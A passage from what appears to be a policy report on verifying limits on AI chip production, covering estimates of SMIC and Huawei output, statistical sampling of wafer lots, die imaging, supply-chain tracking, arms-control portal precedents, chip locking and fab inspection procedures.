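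Bloomberg's sources expected processor output to double instead, and Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million is also much higher than 300,000, mainly because Huawei changed the product. Half of the 1.5 million are a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and the remaining 320,000 are 950s with Chinese or smuggled HBM. Epoch AI estimated the smuggling by dividing unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' monthly revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and it calls this part of its estimate highly speculative.

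Memory supply is therefore useful for estimating how many processors Huawei can finish with HBM, but it is a poor guide to how many dies SMIC is making. SMIC could make dies all year and store them until memory arrived. An agreement that counted only finished processors would miss the stored dies, which Huawei could later turn into processors faster than any fab could make new dies.

### Could intelligence agencies do better?

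Governments have sources that public researchers lack, such as intercepted messages and informants. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks US and Chinese intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's chip count to within 5% without much difficulty. That would be enough for a minimal deal in which both countries gave up some of their chips. He thinks this because neither side is likely to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records would still exist. Both governments could also help by proving to each other how many chips they had.

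According to a reply to Greenblatt, this is plausible, but it is doubtful that anyone can be confident of it. SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's public estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by about 50%, and the reply predicts that intelligence agencies will do no better than independent researchers over the next few years. Records might not help either, because China could reasonably distrust documents from American chipmakers, and the United States could distrust Chinese ones. Small errors also matter more when a deal requires a country to destroy a larger share of its chips. If a country agreed to destroy 90% of its chips but 5% had not been counted, it would keep about 15% of its original stock instead of the intended 10%.

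The SMIC case gives more support to the reply. The US government presumably had classified information in June 2025, and its public figure was still a quarter of what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kessler spoke of production capacity and may have left out processors with TSMC dies, and officials defending export controls had a reason to prefer a low number. But an agency that modelled SMIC from the outside would be as unsure of the share of wafers as everyone else, and careful modelling could not narrow a sixfold range to 5%. It would need a source with access to SMIC's production plans, and might then know the answer almost exactly until the source lost access or SMIC began to keep false plans.

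Even a 5% error would be too large for policing a fab. If Huawei makes 1.5 million processors a year, an error of 5% over three months is nearly 19,000 processors, which contain about 37,500 dies, almost four times the detection goal. Greenblatt was discussing a country's whole stock of chips, for which a 5% error may be tolerable.

### What a declaration would change

SMIC now gains nothing by telling outsiders how many AI dies it makes, and it may lose suppliers if US officials decide the number is too high. Under an agreement, it would have to report wafer starts and yield for each product, as well as its stock of finished dies. Inspectors could then test the reported share of wafers used for the Ascend by examining lots, and refusing to report that share would be a violation.

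Outside estimates would still help find large omissions. If SMIC declared 20,000 advanced wafers a month while its known tools could process 50,000, it would have to show inspectors the idle machines or explain what else they were making. Inspectors could also compare SMIC's die production with Huawei's memory purchases. They would first need to count Huawei's stored dies, wherever it keeps them, because TSMC dies left over from before the agreement could otherwise be used to hide new SMIC dies.

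A dishonest operator can read the public estimates and could declare a false figure near the middle of the range. Governments with better estimates should therefore keep them secret until the fab has filed its first declaration.

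## Sampling wafers and chips to see what was made

Outsiders could not tell how SMIC divided its advanced wafers between AI chips and phone chips, but inspectors inside the fab could estimate the split by closely examining randomly chosen lots. Examining every wafer this way would take far too long.

### How many lots to check

Suppose the reference fab's operator has declared 13 AI lots as phone processors, and inspectors have already counted the lots to confirm that the operator's list is complete. The first lot they draw has 2,387 chances in 2,400 of being honest. If it is, 2,386 of the remaining 2,399 are honest, and so on. The chance of missing all 13 false lots in n draws is therefore

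(2,387 ÷ 2,400) × (2,386 ÷ 2,399) × … , with n factors.

For d false lots among N, the chance P of finding at least one is

P = 1 − [(N − d)! × (N − n)!] ÷ [N! × (N − d − n)!],

where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. With 100 draws, P is only 43%. It reaches 95% at 493 draws, which is about one lot in five, or five to six a day.

A simpler formula, n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d)), gives 494. The IAEA also uses an approximation to plan its nuclear inspections, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that it never overstates the sample size by more than three items in cases that matter for safeguards.

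If all 493 lots checked are as declared, inspectors can say that they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one false lot if there had been 13. This doesn't mean that the fab is 95% likely to be honest. The number of checks needed depends heavily on how many false lots there are and where they could be.

| Situation | Lots to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 false lot among 2,400 | 2,280 |
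| 7 false lots | 835 |
| 13 false lots | 493 |
| 26 false lots | 260 |
| 130 false lots | 54 |
| 13 false lots among the 1,800 not declared as AI chips | 370 |
| 13 false lots every three months, found within a year | About 45 a month |

The row with seven lots covers the case where the AI dies have a yield of 90% instead of 49%, since seven lots would then be enough for 10,000 working dies. IAEA sampling plans assume that every item in a group holds the same amount of material, and *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary. For a fab, the safest sampling plan would assume the highest believable yield.

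Monthly checks save work only if the operator cheats repeatedly. Inspectors checking 45 lots a month would have a 53% chance of finding a false lot in the first three months and a 95% chance within a year. By then the fab could have made 40,000 hidden dies. An operator that cheated once and stopped would have a 47% chance of escaping detection.

But cheating more slowly would not help the operator. If it spread the 13 lots over a year and inspectors kept checking one lot in five, each false lot would be just as likely to be checked. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* reaches a similar result for data centres, where a cheater could use fewer chips for a longer time. Inspectors would sample each chip more times, so the cheater's chance of evading them would rise by less than 5%.

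Border officials use the same mathematics to look for pests. In tables from NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, a sample of 20 from a shipment of 1,000 has a 95% chance of revealing an infestation of 14%. A NAPPO course calls it "not technically defensible" to check a fixed percentage of every shipment. For a given rate of infestation, the same percentage is much more likely to detect pests in a large shipment than in a small one. But chip inspectors would be looking for a fixed number of dies, whatever the size of the fab, so a fixed percentage works well for them. A fab with twice as many lots would need 987 checks, still about one in five.

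Twenty fabs like the reference fab would need about 39,000 lot checks a year. For comparison, Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year when they take inventory at nuclear sites.

### Sorting lots by risk

Inspectors could save more work by concentrating on suspicious lots, such as engineering lots that run the whole recipe or orders from companies with no known products. Suppose they pick out 300 such lots from the 1,800 not declared as AI chips. If all 13 false lots are among them, checking 61 of the 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But an operator that knows what inspectors find suspicious will put its false lots among the other 1,500. If inspectors check only 40 of those, they have a 30% chance of finding one.

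The IAEA also sorts nuclear material into groups, and assumes that the state will choose whichever way of cheating is hardest to detect. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented but realistic uranium plant with 1,800 cylinders in three groups. Inspectors make 137 measurements, but the state could limit its risk of detection to 11.2% by taking some material from each of two groups. Inspectors of a fab should therefore calculate their chance of detection on the assumption that the operator will spread undeclared production across the groups in whatever way is hardest to detect. Sorting is safest when it relies on something the operator can't change, such as a foreign customer's own record of what it received.

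Bevill and colleagues also separate the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of recognising it. If inspectors recognise only 80% of the false lots they check, they need about 620 checks at the reference fab instead of 493.

The operator could also put a single AI wafer in each of 318 phone lots. Inspectors would then need to open about 22 lots if they examined all 25 wafers in each, or about 560 if they examined one wafer per lot. Because they don't know which method the operator has chosen, a sensible plan is to examine one randomly chosen wafer from each of 560 lots. This also gives better than a 95% chance of finding at least one false lot if the operator has made 13 wholly false lots instead.

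### From reading a label to removing layers

A blank wafer doesn't show which chips will be made on it. The outlines of the dies appear once the fab has printed and etched the first layer. If the reference fab's 80 layers take equal time, this happens about a day after the wafer enters production, and only about 30 of the 2,400 carriers on the line hold wafers with no pattern. Over the following weeks, the fab adds the transistor layers, which show the arrangement of logic cells, the small standard circuits that engineers use to build a chip. The fab adds the wiring between the cells later, and electrical tests aren't possible until that wiring is nearly complete.

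Inspectors would use quick checks on many lots and slow ones on a few. The microscope time in the table comes from a published experiment, and the other times and costs are rough estimates.

| Check | Time | Cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carrier and wafer identifiers | About a minute per lot | Labour only | None |
| Photograph a wafer and measure its dies | About 10 minutes | A few dollars, once the camera is installed | None, if the wafer stays in clean air |
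| Compare the image with the registered design | Minutes to an hour of computing | Low | None |
| Test the dies electrically | Minutes to hours per wafer | Low with existing equipment; tens of thousands of dollars for a new set of probes | Tiny marks on the contacts |
| Remove layers and use an electron microscope | About 37 hours per square millimetre, plus preparation | A few thousand dollars per square millimetre | Destroys the die |

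Identifiers show only that the right wafer is in the right carrier. A photograph is far more useful, because even a poor camera can distinguish an 800 mm² AI die from a 100 mm² phone processor. Trippel and colleagues assume that a dishonest foundry would never enlarge a customer's chip to fit in extra circuits, because the customer would easily notice.

A photograph may also be quick enough to make sampling unnecessary at this stage. The reference fab starts about 26 lots a day. At 10 minutes each, one camera could photograph a wafer from every lot in less than five hours a day. That would catch any lot labeled as phone chips but made up entirely of large AI dies. The operator could still evade this check by scattering single AI wafers among phone lots, or by building its AI processor from several dies the size of a phone processor.

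Inspectors would compare the image with the registered design to catch small AI dies. Visible light cannot resolve individual transistors on an advanced chip, but it can show larger features, such as blocks of memory and rows of identical computing units. Metal wiring covers these on a nearly finished wafer, so inspectors might look through its back with infrared light, which passes through silicon. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* notes that infrared images show limited detail. X-ray tomography can show much more without damaging the chip, but so far it has needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays.

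An electrical test would immediately expose a crude false label, such as an AI die declared as a phone processor, because the die's contacts would not line up with the phone processor's test equipment. The test is weaker against a die that does its declared job and something else. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors* explains that the industry designs its tests to show whether a chip does what it should, and that they rarely reveal what else it can do. A declared server processor could pass every test even if it also had a large undeclared block for multiplying matrices.

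The slowest check shows the circuits themselves. In the usual version, described in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), technicians remove the chip from its package and polish or etch away one layer at a time. They photograph each layer and compare the photographs with those of a chip known to be correct.

Cutting a piece from an unfinished wafer would ruin the rest, which at the reference fab might mean losing 31 good AI dies or nearly 600 good phone processors. Inspectors should therefore wait until the wafer is finished and tested, then take a failed die. It has the same layout as the working dies, and nobody can sell it.

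### How reliably images match a layout

The best public figures come from research on hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether microscope images could reveal such changes in four chips. One team altered the design files in 40 places, which had the same effect on the comparison as altering the chips. The other team milled each chip from the back, dissolved the remaining silicon to expose the lowest layer, and photographed it with an electron microscope. Software then compared the images with the altered files, cell by cell.

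It found all 16 places where the files showed an empty filler cell but the chip had a working cell, with 21 false alarms. Cells swapped for a different type were harder to find. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalysed the same images in 2026 with a method that compares the positions of vias, the small vertical connections in each cell.

| Process | Swapped cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Swapped cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
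|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The four chips had 3.4 million cells in total, so even hundreds of false alarms are a tiny share. Many of the errors came from dirt or poor images. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, and recommends working in a cleanroom. The newer software produced thousands of false alarms at 65 nanometres because it misclassified bright spots in the images as vias.

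Cleaner images would still not distinguish some cells. The 2026 analysis found five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometre process that do different jobs but have identical patterns of vias. Most pair a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, with an inverter, which reverses it. In a simulated processor, swapping just two such cells switched off the check that stops ordinary programs from reading protected memory. Designers can avoid this weakness by not using the lookalike cells. Doing so made the test design only 0.013% larger.

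Inspectors looking for false labels have a much easier task. If an AI die is declared as a phone processor, nearly every patch of its circuitry will differ from the registered design, so a few missed cells or false alarms won't matter. But the published tests only go down to 28 nanometres. According to the 2026 paper, cells will probably look more alike on newer processes, so error rates for a 7-nanometre AI chip could be much higher.

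Time is a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Photographing just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph an 800 mm² AI die. But a patch a tenth of a millimetre on each side would take only about 22 minutes and contain some 15,000 cells, more than enough to tell one product from another. A few patches chosen at random after the operator has handed over the die would usually show which product it is. Newer processes would require finer images, which take longer.

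### Choosing and protecting the samples

These calculations assume that inspectors examine the same lots they drew. If the operator could always swap a false lot for a genuine one before inspectors opened it, no sample would be large enough. If it succeeded half the time, inspectors would need about 990 checks instead of 493. Fab transport systems can deliver a carrier within minutes, so an operator that received the sample list a day ahead would have plenty of time to make the swap.

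Inspectors should therefore draw one lot at a time and check it before drawing the next. Once they announce a lot, its carrier should stay where it is until an inspector reaches it. If the carrier is inside a machine, the inspector can wait at the machine's exit. In Baker's hypothetical scheme for AI chips, inspectors at data centres could watch the exits of rooms and buildings, in case staff move chips to places that inspectors have already searched or don't plan to search. Inspectors in a fab could watch exits for carriers in the same way. Some wafers must reach their next step within a set time, so inspectors would need to photograph them quickly or check them after that step.

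The operator might also worry that inspectors were choosing lots to learn a particular customer's secrets. Both sides can prevent this by choosing the lot together. Each side picks a number from 1 to 2,400 and sends the other a cryptographic hash of it, combined with secret random digits. They then reveal their numbers and add them, subtracting 2,400 if the total is higher than that. If inspectors picked 1,731 and the operator picked 1,204, the total is 2,935, so they check lot 535. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's.

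A more elaborate trick would be to engrave the same identifier on two wafers, one with AI dies and one with phone processors, and show inspectors only the phone-processor wafer. Inspectors could expose this by finding both wafers during a stocktake.

Slower checks have to be done away from the production line. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that data centre inspectors could send chips to a neutral site to be examined, and that tamper-evident packaging would make interference easier to spot. Fab inspectors could take three failed dies from the same wafer and photograph the scratches and defects that make each one unique. The inspectors and the operator would then both seal all three. One die would go to the laboratory, the operator would keep another, and a third party would store the last in case of a dispute. Chemical weapons inspectors also split their samples. The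 laboratory would receive its die under a code number, mixed with known phone and AI dies, so that its staff could not favour either side and inspectors could measure how often the staff made mistakes.

A clean laboratory result covers only the wafer the die came from. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could use a separate mask to alter only part of a batch, so destructive tests on a few chips can't clear the rest. Inspectors would still need to make the full number of random checks, but they would use the microscope only on lots that looked doubtful in a photograph and on a small random sample of the others.

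Inspectors also need a rule for samples that never arrive. An operator that learns inspectors want lot 535 could drop the carrier or report that a machine destroyed the wafers. An agreement should count such a lot as a failed check until inspectors have examined the fragments, which would still carry the pattern.

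## Following chips from the fab through packaging and test

A wafer lot that passes every check in the fab can still disappear before it becomes processors. The wafers change hands several times after they leave, and they are soon cut into dies small enough to carry in a pocket. Even so, Scher and Thiergart expect tracking AI chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Developers may learn to train one model across many small sites, but chips come from a narrow supply chain.

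### From wafer test to serial number

A foundry usually sends finished wafers wherever its customer directs, so the customer may own them without handling them. The packaging plant grinds the wafers thinner and then cuts them into dies. A machine uses each wafer map to pick out the good dies for assembly.

| Stage | Who holds the goods | What to count | How wafers or dies could leave the record |
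|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Fab or test company | Wafers; good and bad dies on each | Staff mark working dies as failures |
| Uncut stock | Fab, packaging plant or warehouse | Boxes, and wafers in each | Someone refills a box with other wafers |
| Shipment | Freight company | Boxes and seals | A box goes to an undeclared plant |
| Cutting | Packaging plant | Wafers in; dies picked; rejects | Staff list good dies as broken by the saw |
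| Assembly with memory | Packaging plant | Dies, memory stacks and packages | Dies go into packages that nobody records |
| Final test | Packaging plant or test company | Processors that pass and fail | Staff list working processors as failures |
| Serial number and dispatch | Packaging plant, then customer | Serial numbers, matched to the dies inside | Two processors share a number |

The record of where a chip came from is weakest when the wafer is cut into dies. A camera can read the identifier engraved on a wafer, but a loose die usually has no visible label, and any number stored inside it can be read only when the die is powered. Until then, only the wafer map and the picking machine's log show where a die came from, so inspectors would want their own camera on that machine.

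The packaging plant can blame missing dies on breakage, and a false loss of 2% would hide almost as many dies as the detection goal. Inspectors should therefore see the remains of broken dies, as with the fab's rejects. They should also assume that a failed processor contains a working die until someone crushes it, because the fault may be in the memory.

Counting memory stacks, which come from a different supplier, provides a second check. If each processor takes one die and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 10,000 hidden processors need 60,000 stacks, and only a few companies make them. This check would miss dies held in storage, as at Huawei, and processors that use ordinary memory.

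### Sealed boxes and uncut stock

To connect the fab's count with the packaging plant's, inspectors could watch staff load each shipping box, record the wafers' identifiers and close the box with a seal that has a random, hard-to-copy pattern. At the packaging plant, a second team would compare the seal with a photograph of the original, watch staff open the box and read the identifiers again. Both teams need to watch because an intact seal shows only that the box stayed closed during shipping.

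The fab's shipping records should exactly match the packaging plant's receiving records. Companies could compare them without inspectors. According to SEMI, AMD's Prabhu Jayanna proposes a chip record that would extend through packaging to distribution. But records from a packaging plant under the same state's authority as the fab would be weak evidence.

Some boxes wait for months because the customer has no memory or no orders, and Huawei's stock of TSMC dies shows how large such a reserve can become. If the reference fab's customers kept six months of AI wafers uncut, they would have 30,000 wafers in 1,200 boxes, with about 940,000 good dies. If inspectors had sealed every box, one person could check all the seals in about 20 hours, at a minute each. Without seals, inspectors would have to open about 246 randomly chosen boxes for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 13 that someone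 had emptied or refilled.

The stock of uncut wafers would also matter if a state left the agreement. Epoch AI estimates that it takes five months to get from wafer start to finished processor, which implies that a state could turn uncut wafers into processors in about two months. An agreement might therefore cap the number of good dies in storage.

### Portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

Inspectors have watched factory exits before, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors outside one plant in the other's territory, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence but could not go inside, according to an official history, the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring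 Inspections*.

The Americans watched a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage and canister. But the SS-25's second stage was longer, at 3.07 metres compared with 2.87 for the SS-20. Inspectors measured the railcars leaving the plant and used an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the second stage inside the canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened.

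Soviet inspectors watched a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. The Americans built a two-mile fence and a single exit road that every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage had to use. About 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors needed to examine few of them, because they were looking only for missile stages and for cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres.

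The worst dispute began on 1 March 1990, when a missile left Votkinsk before the Soviet side had accepted CargoScan as ready for use. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the railcar waited under American observation until 9 March, when plant officials announced that it would leave. The inspectors had the canister opened instead of scanning it, but two more railcars then left unscanned. After the US Secretary of State protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures, and scanning began by the end of the month.

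The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated that the United States would spend $105–110 million to set up the Magna portal and $45–50 million for Votkinsk. Most of the Magna money reportedly went to protecting nearby communications from Soviet eavesdropping. CargoScan cost about $40 million, including development.

Running the portals cost less than expected. The budget office had predicted $30–50 million a year for the two sites, but Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, cites a later estimate of $12.4 million by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US government's auditor. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) notes that the accounts left out the salaries of full-time military staff and some civilians, so the true figure was higher. Even $12.4 million was about ten times the cost of a year's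 short-notice inspections, and Krass doubted that the portals were worth it. Later treaties relied on them less. Monitoring ended at both sites on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

### A portal for wafer boxes

A portal would work well for a fab's declared shipments. The reference fab sends out about 26 boxes of finished wafers a day, or roughly 180 a week, fewer than half the number of vehicles that passed through Magna's gate. Inspectors could photograph a wafer from every box and use the size of its dies as inspectors at Votkinsk used the length of a missile's second stage. The portal would need a small cleanroom because staff would have to open the boxes in clean air.

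Everything else that leaves the site is harder to check. At Magna, inspectors could ignore anything smaller than a missile stage. The 318 wafers of a hidden run would fit in 13 boxes, each about 40 cm across, which could go out among empty chemical drums or machine parts, so inspectors would have to X-ray or open nearly all outgoing freight. Staff could not easily smuggle whole wafers out under their clothes, because the wafers are fragile and at least 30 cm across.

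Cut dies are much easier to smuggle. Ten thousand weigh about 14 kg and take up about six litres, not counting padding. An employee could carry 50 in a small padded case, so moving all 10,000 would take 200 trips, or just over two a day for three months. Inspectors could reduce this risk by keeping wafer saws out of the fab and searching staff at random. Where a company packages chips on the same site, putting one fence around both plants and counting the finished processors would make more sense.

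Shipments from a fab also cannot wait long while inspectors resolve a dispute. A nine-day hold like the one at Votkinsk would leave about 230 boxes at the reference fab's gate. Opening canisters gave the Americans a second way to check a missile when they could not use the X-ray machine. A chip agreement should similarly let inspectors examine wafers by hand if their cameras fail.

Companies would probably object more to the searches and delays than to the cost. The United States paid to inspect one plant and to host inspectors at another, so GAO's $12.4 million is a rough guide to what one portal costs both sides together. That is about $33 million a year at today's prices, or $660 million for 20 fabs, not counting the salaries that GAO's figure omits. By comparison, a single advanced fab can cost more than $20 billion.

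### Identifiers built into the chip

A chip that could prove its own identity would be easier to follow after the wafer is cut. A dishonest fab could write the same permanent number into two dies, but it could not easily copy a physical fingerprint, because chips from the same mask and process still differ slightly (*Arbiter PUF*, 2025). A circuit that produces such a fingerprint is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). In a version described in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025), each bit comes from a small memory cell that settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny variations in the silicon. Each bit takes only six logic gates, plus shared circuits to control the readings and correct errors.

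Suppose the identifier has 128 bits. Readings from two different chips should differ in about 64 bits, while two readings of the same chip might differ in about six if 5% of the bits are unstable. If inspectors treat readings that differ in 30 bits or fewer as the same chip, they will mistake two different chips for the same one less than once in a billion comparisons.

Someone still has to find the chip before reading its identifier. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would report their location remotely by answering servers around the world. A fast enough answer would show that the chip is near the server that contacted it. An owner who extracted a chip's private key could fake the answers. The owner of an undeclared chip would not need to, because the chip would not be on the list that the servers contact.

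### Chips that stay locked until the designer opens them

Designers have long worried about a similar kind of cheating, in which a foundry makes extra copies of a chip and sells them secretly. Koushanfar points out in *Hardware Metering* that a foundry can do this because it needs the complete layout to make the chip. Hardware metering is a set of methods for tracking chips after manufacture. *S4oC* (2020), a paper on secure chip design, distinguishes passive metering, which only identifies chips, from active metering, which also lets the designer control them.

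Alkabani and Koushanfar introduced the first active scheme in *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (2007). The designer adds many useless states to the chip's control circuit. When a new chip first powers up, its manufacturing variations put it in one of these states, where it cannot work. The foundry reads out the state and sends it to the designer, who knows how the states connect and returns a code, the inputs that lead the chip to normal operation. Koushanfar describes every chip as uniquely locked as soon as it exists, in *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance* (2012). The designer can therefore count the working chips by counting the codes it has sent.

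Logic locking adds gates that need a secret key. In a simple version, the designer places an XOR gate on a wire and connects its second input to one bit of the key. If the bit is 0, the signal passes unchanged, and if it is 1, the gate inverts it. With 128 such gates there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a wrong one makes the chip give wrong answers. The foundry never receives the key. *Defense-in-Depth* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) explains that finished chips go to a trusted site, where staff store the key in protected memory. If every copy of a design uses the same key, anyone who obtains a leaked key can unlock every copy.

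Locking has a poor record so far. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, say that researchers have successfully challenged most schemes. Rahman and colleagues found no defence that held up against every main class of attack, and noted that a foundry has the advanced laboratory equipment needed to read a key out of a finished chip. Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, describe a "cat-and-mouse game" in which many methods failed because they were not based on provably secure algorithms. Their design uses a cipher and resists the known attacks, but it is too new to have faced many others.

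A working lock would close two gaps in the earlier checks. An operator can print extra wafers with registered AI masks, but the lock is part of the mask pattern, so the extra dies would be locked too. The operator can also record good dies as failures, but those dies would be useless without codes.

All this assumes the designer wants to stop the foundry from cheating. Nvidia would have good reason to withhold codes from a foundry that made extra Nvidia chips. But if a state wanted Huawei and SMIC to make 10,000 undeclared dies, it could tell Huawei to unlock them. The lock would not have stopped Sophgo either, because Sophgo was the customer and would have had the codes for its own order.

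### Who should hold the keys

An international body could issue the codes instead. Each AI chip would contain a circuit that checks the body's digital signature. After wafer test, the fab would send the body the identifier of every good die, and the body would sign as many as the agreement allowed. A die would work only after it received a signature for its own identifier. The reference fab would need about 5,200 signatures a day, which one ordinary computer could produce in seconds. The body would not need to see the rest of the chip's design.

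The designer and foundry could still leave the signature check out of a secret version of the chip, or add a hidden way around it. Random checks of the layout would probably miss such a small change, so inspectors would have to examine the lock and its connections on every design and confirm that production wafers matched the design they had examined. The fab also has to test dies before they are unlocked, so the test mode must not be useful for real computing.

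States would worry about giving anyone this power. A thief with the signing key could unlock unlimited chips, and a rival with influence over the body could block a country's supply. The body could split the key among five states so that any three could sign together, and issue signatures automatically up to each country's limit. A lock that opens permanently would also reassure buyers, because nobody could use it to switch off their chips later. But the scheme would apply only to new designs, so for years inspectors would still have to track chips without locks by counting them.

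## Inspecting a working cleanroom

Many checks on a declared fab require inspectors to go inside to open carriers, look for hidden scanners and test the wafer counters. Few outsiders see an advanced production line, and even footage is unusual enough that Tom's Hardware headlined a 2025 article *TSMC gives an ultra-rare video look inside its fabs*. But Intel let journalists into its new Fab 52 in Arizona around the time it opened in October 2025, and their accounts give a fair idea of what an inspector would find.

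### From the front desk to the production line

Fabs restrict what visitors can bring in and what they can disclose. At TSMC's site in Arizona, a receptionist took a reporter's phone and driving licence in exchange for a badge, and a security guard escorted the tour, according to AZ Big Media. MobileSyrup (2025) reports that Intel banned phones and smartwatches because their signals might interfere with equipment, and cameras mostly because the fab also makes chips for other companies. Intel also told visitors not to identify the makers of the machines, according to MySmartPrice's *Inside Intel Fab 52*. Inspectors would need exemptions from some of these rules, because their job includes taking photographs and writing down serial numbers.

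They would then put on hair nets, a hood, a body suit, safety glasses, and two pairs each of gloves and boots. Experienced staff can do this in under five minutes, but they must repeat it after every meal or trip to the toilet. Fab 52 is a class 10 cleanroom, which means a cubic foot of air holds at most ten particles of half a micrometre or larger. Air flows down from the ceiling and out through a perforated floor, and the fab replaces all of it six times a minute. The lights are yellow because shorter wavelengths would expose the resist.

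An inspector would see many machines and almost no wafers. ServeTheHome's *Intel Fab 52 in Chandler Arizona is Running 18A* (2025) describes machines set close together, with robots on ceiling tracks lowering sealed wafer carriers to them on four wires. Nobody carries wafers by hand, and many of the people on the floor are there to maintain the machines. TSMC's Arizona fab has about 3,000 staff and 700 carriers on its tracks, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026).

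The buildings are very large. Each Intel fab has at least 250,000 square feet (23,000 m²), according to the company's *How a Fab is Built* (2023). Each phase of TSMC's Fab 18, which makes 3- and 5-nanometre chips, has 58,000 m² of cleanroom, about twice the standard size according to TSMC. Intel's Fab 42 has 1,300 tools, according to Intel's *Press Kit*. The largest tools are the EUV scanners, which each measure roughly 10 by 5 by 4 metres and weigh about 150 tonnes. Intel's Arizona campus will have at least 15 of them, according to 3DTested.

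The cleanroom is one of four levels in a fab. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, fans and air-conditioning equipment sit above it. The level below the cleanroom holds thousands of pumps and power cabinets, and the pipes that carry gases, liquids and waste to and from each tool. The bottom level holds chillers, compressors and the main pipes. Staff on the two lower levels don't need cleanroom suits, so some inspectors could start work there while others put on their suits.

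Those pipes are also the main danger, because they carry silane, which can catch fire when it meets air; arsine, which is extremely poisonous; and hydrofluoric acid. Inspectors would need safety training and would have to leave when an alarm sounded. An operator could set off a false alarm to force them out, so an agreement should let inspectors watch the exits during an evacuation and resume the visit afterwards.

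### What inspectors could learn by looking

A visit is a good way to check the building and its machines. Inspectors can read the maker's plate on each tool and compare the tool's position with the declared floor plan. An undeclared EUV scanner would cover only about 52 m², or 0.2% of a 29,000 m² cleanroom, but it would be hard to conceal because it needs a stiff foundation to limit vibration and additional equipment on the level below. Inspectors could measure the building inside and out with a laser to look for hidden space. They could also follow the pipes on the level below and ask to see any spot where a pipe goes up but the plan shows no tool.

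But the plan would soon be out of date. heise online's *Manufacturing process 18A* observes that a fab is never really finished, and that workers assemble new machines over many weeks while others process wafers a few metres away. Intel told MobileSyrup that a new EUV scanner takes 14 weeks from arrival to production. An operator could describe a working scanner as still under installation, so inspectors should seal any tool that the operator says is not ready.

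Intel's overhead tracks carry wafers among all four of its Arizona factories. If inspectors had access to only one building, the operator could send the hidden carriers to another until the inspectors left. The declared site should therefore include every building that the tracks reach.

Inspectors can confirm that a chosen lot is in its recorded location, but they can't see which chip is on the wafers until staff open the carrier. They also learn little from a visit about yields or about lots that have already left the fab.

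Interviews might reveal some past activity. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claim, including those about chip production. Inspectors could choose ten technicians at random, ask each separately which tools they had repaired that week, and compare the answers with the logs. If the state were part of the scheme, employees would have good reason to lie, but the operator would have to coach everyone inspectors might choose.

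### A one-day visit to the reference fab

Suppose the reference fab has 1,000 tools, including its 25 scanners, in a 29,000 m² cleanroom. Ten inspectors arrive with two hours' notice. The inspectors and the operator have already agreed on how to cover sensitive equipment, and both sides have examined the camera.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Inspectors notify the state and the fab |
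| 08:00 | They arrive. Two watch the freight doors and the tracks to other buildings, and no wafers leave from now on. The operator hands over its list of lots and their positions, and its current floor plan |
| 08:30 | Safety briefing. Two inspectors go to the lower levels, and five put on suits |
| 09:30 | Overhead transport stops for 30 minutes. Inspectors check that randomly chosen carriers are where the list places them |
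| 10:00 | Transport restarts. One pair begins checking tools, and another draws lots one at a time and photographs a wafer from each. One inspector interviews staff, and the leader deals with disputes |
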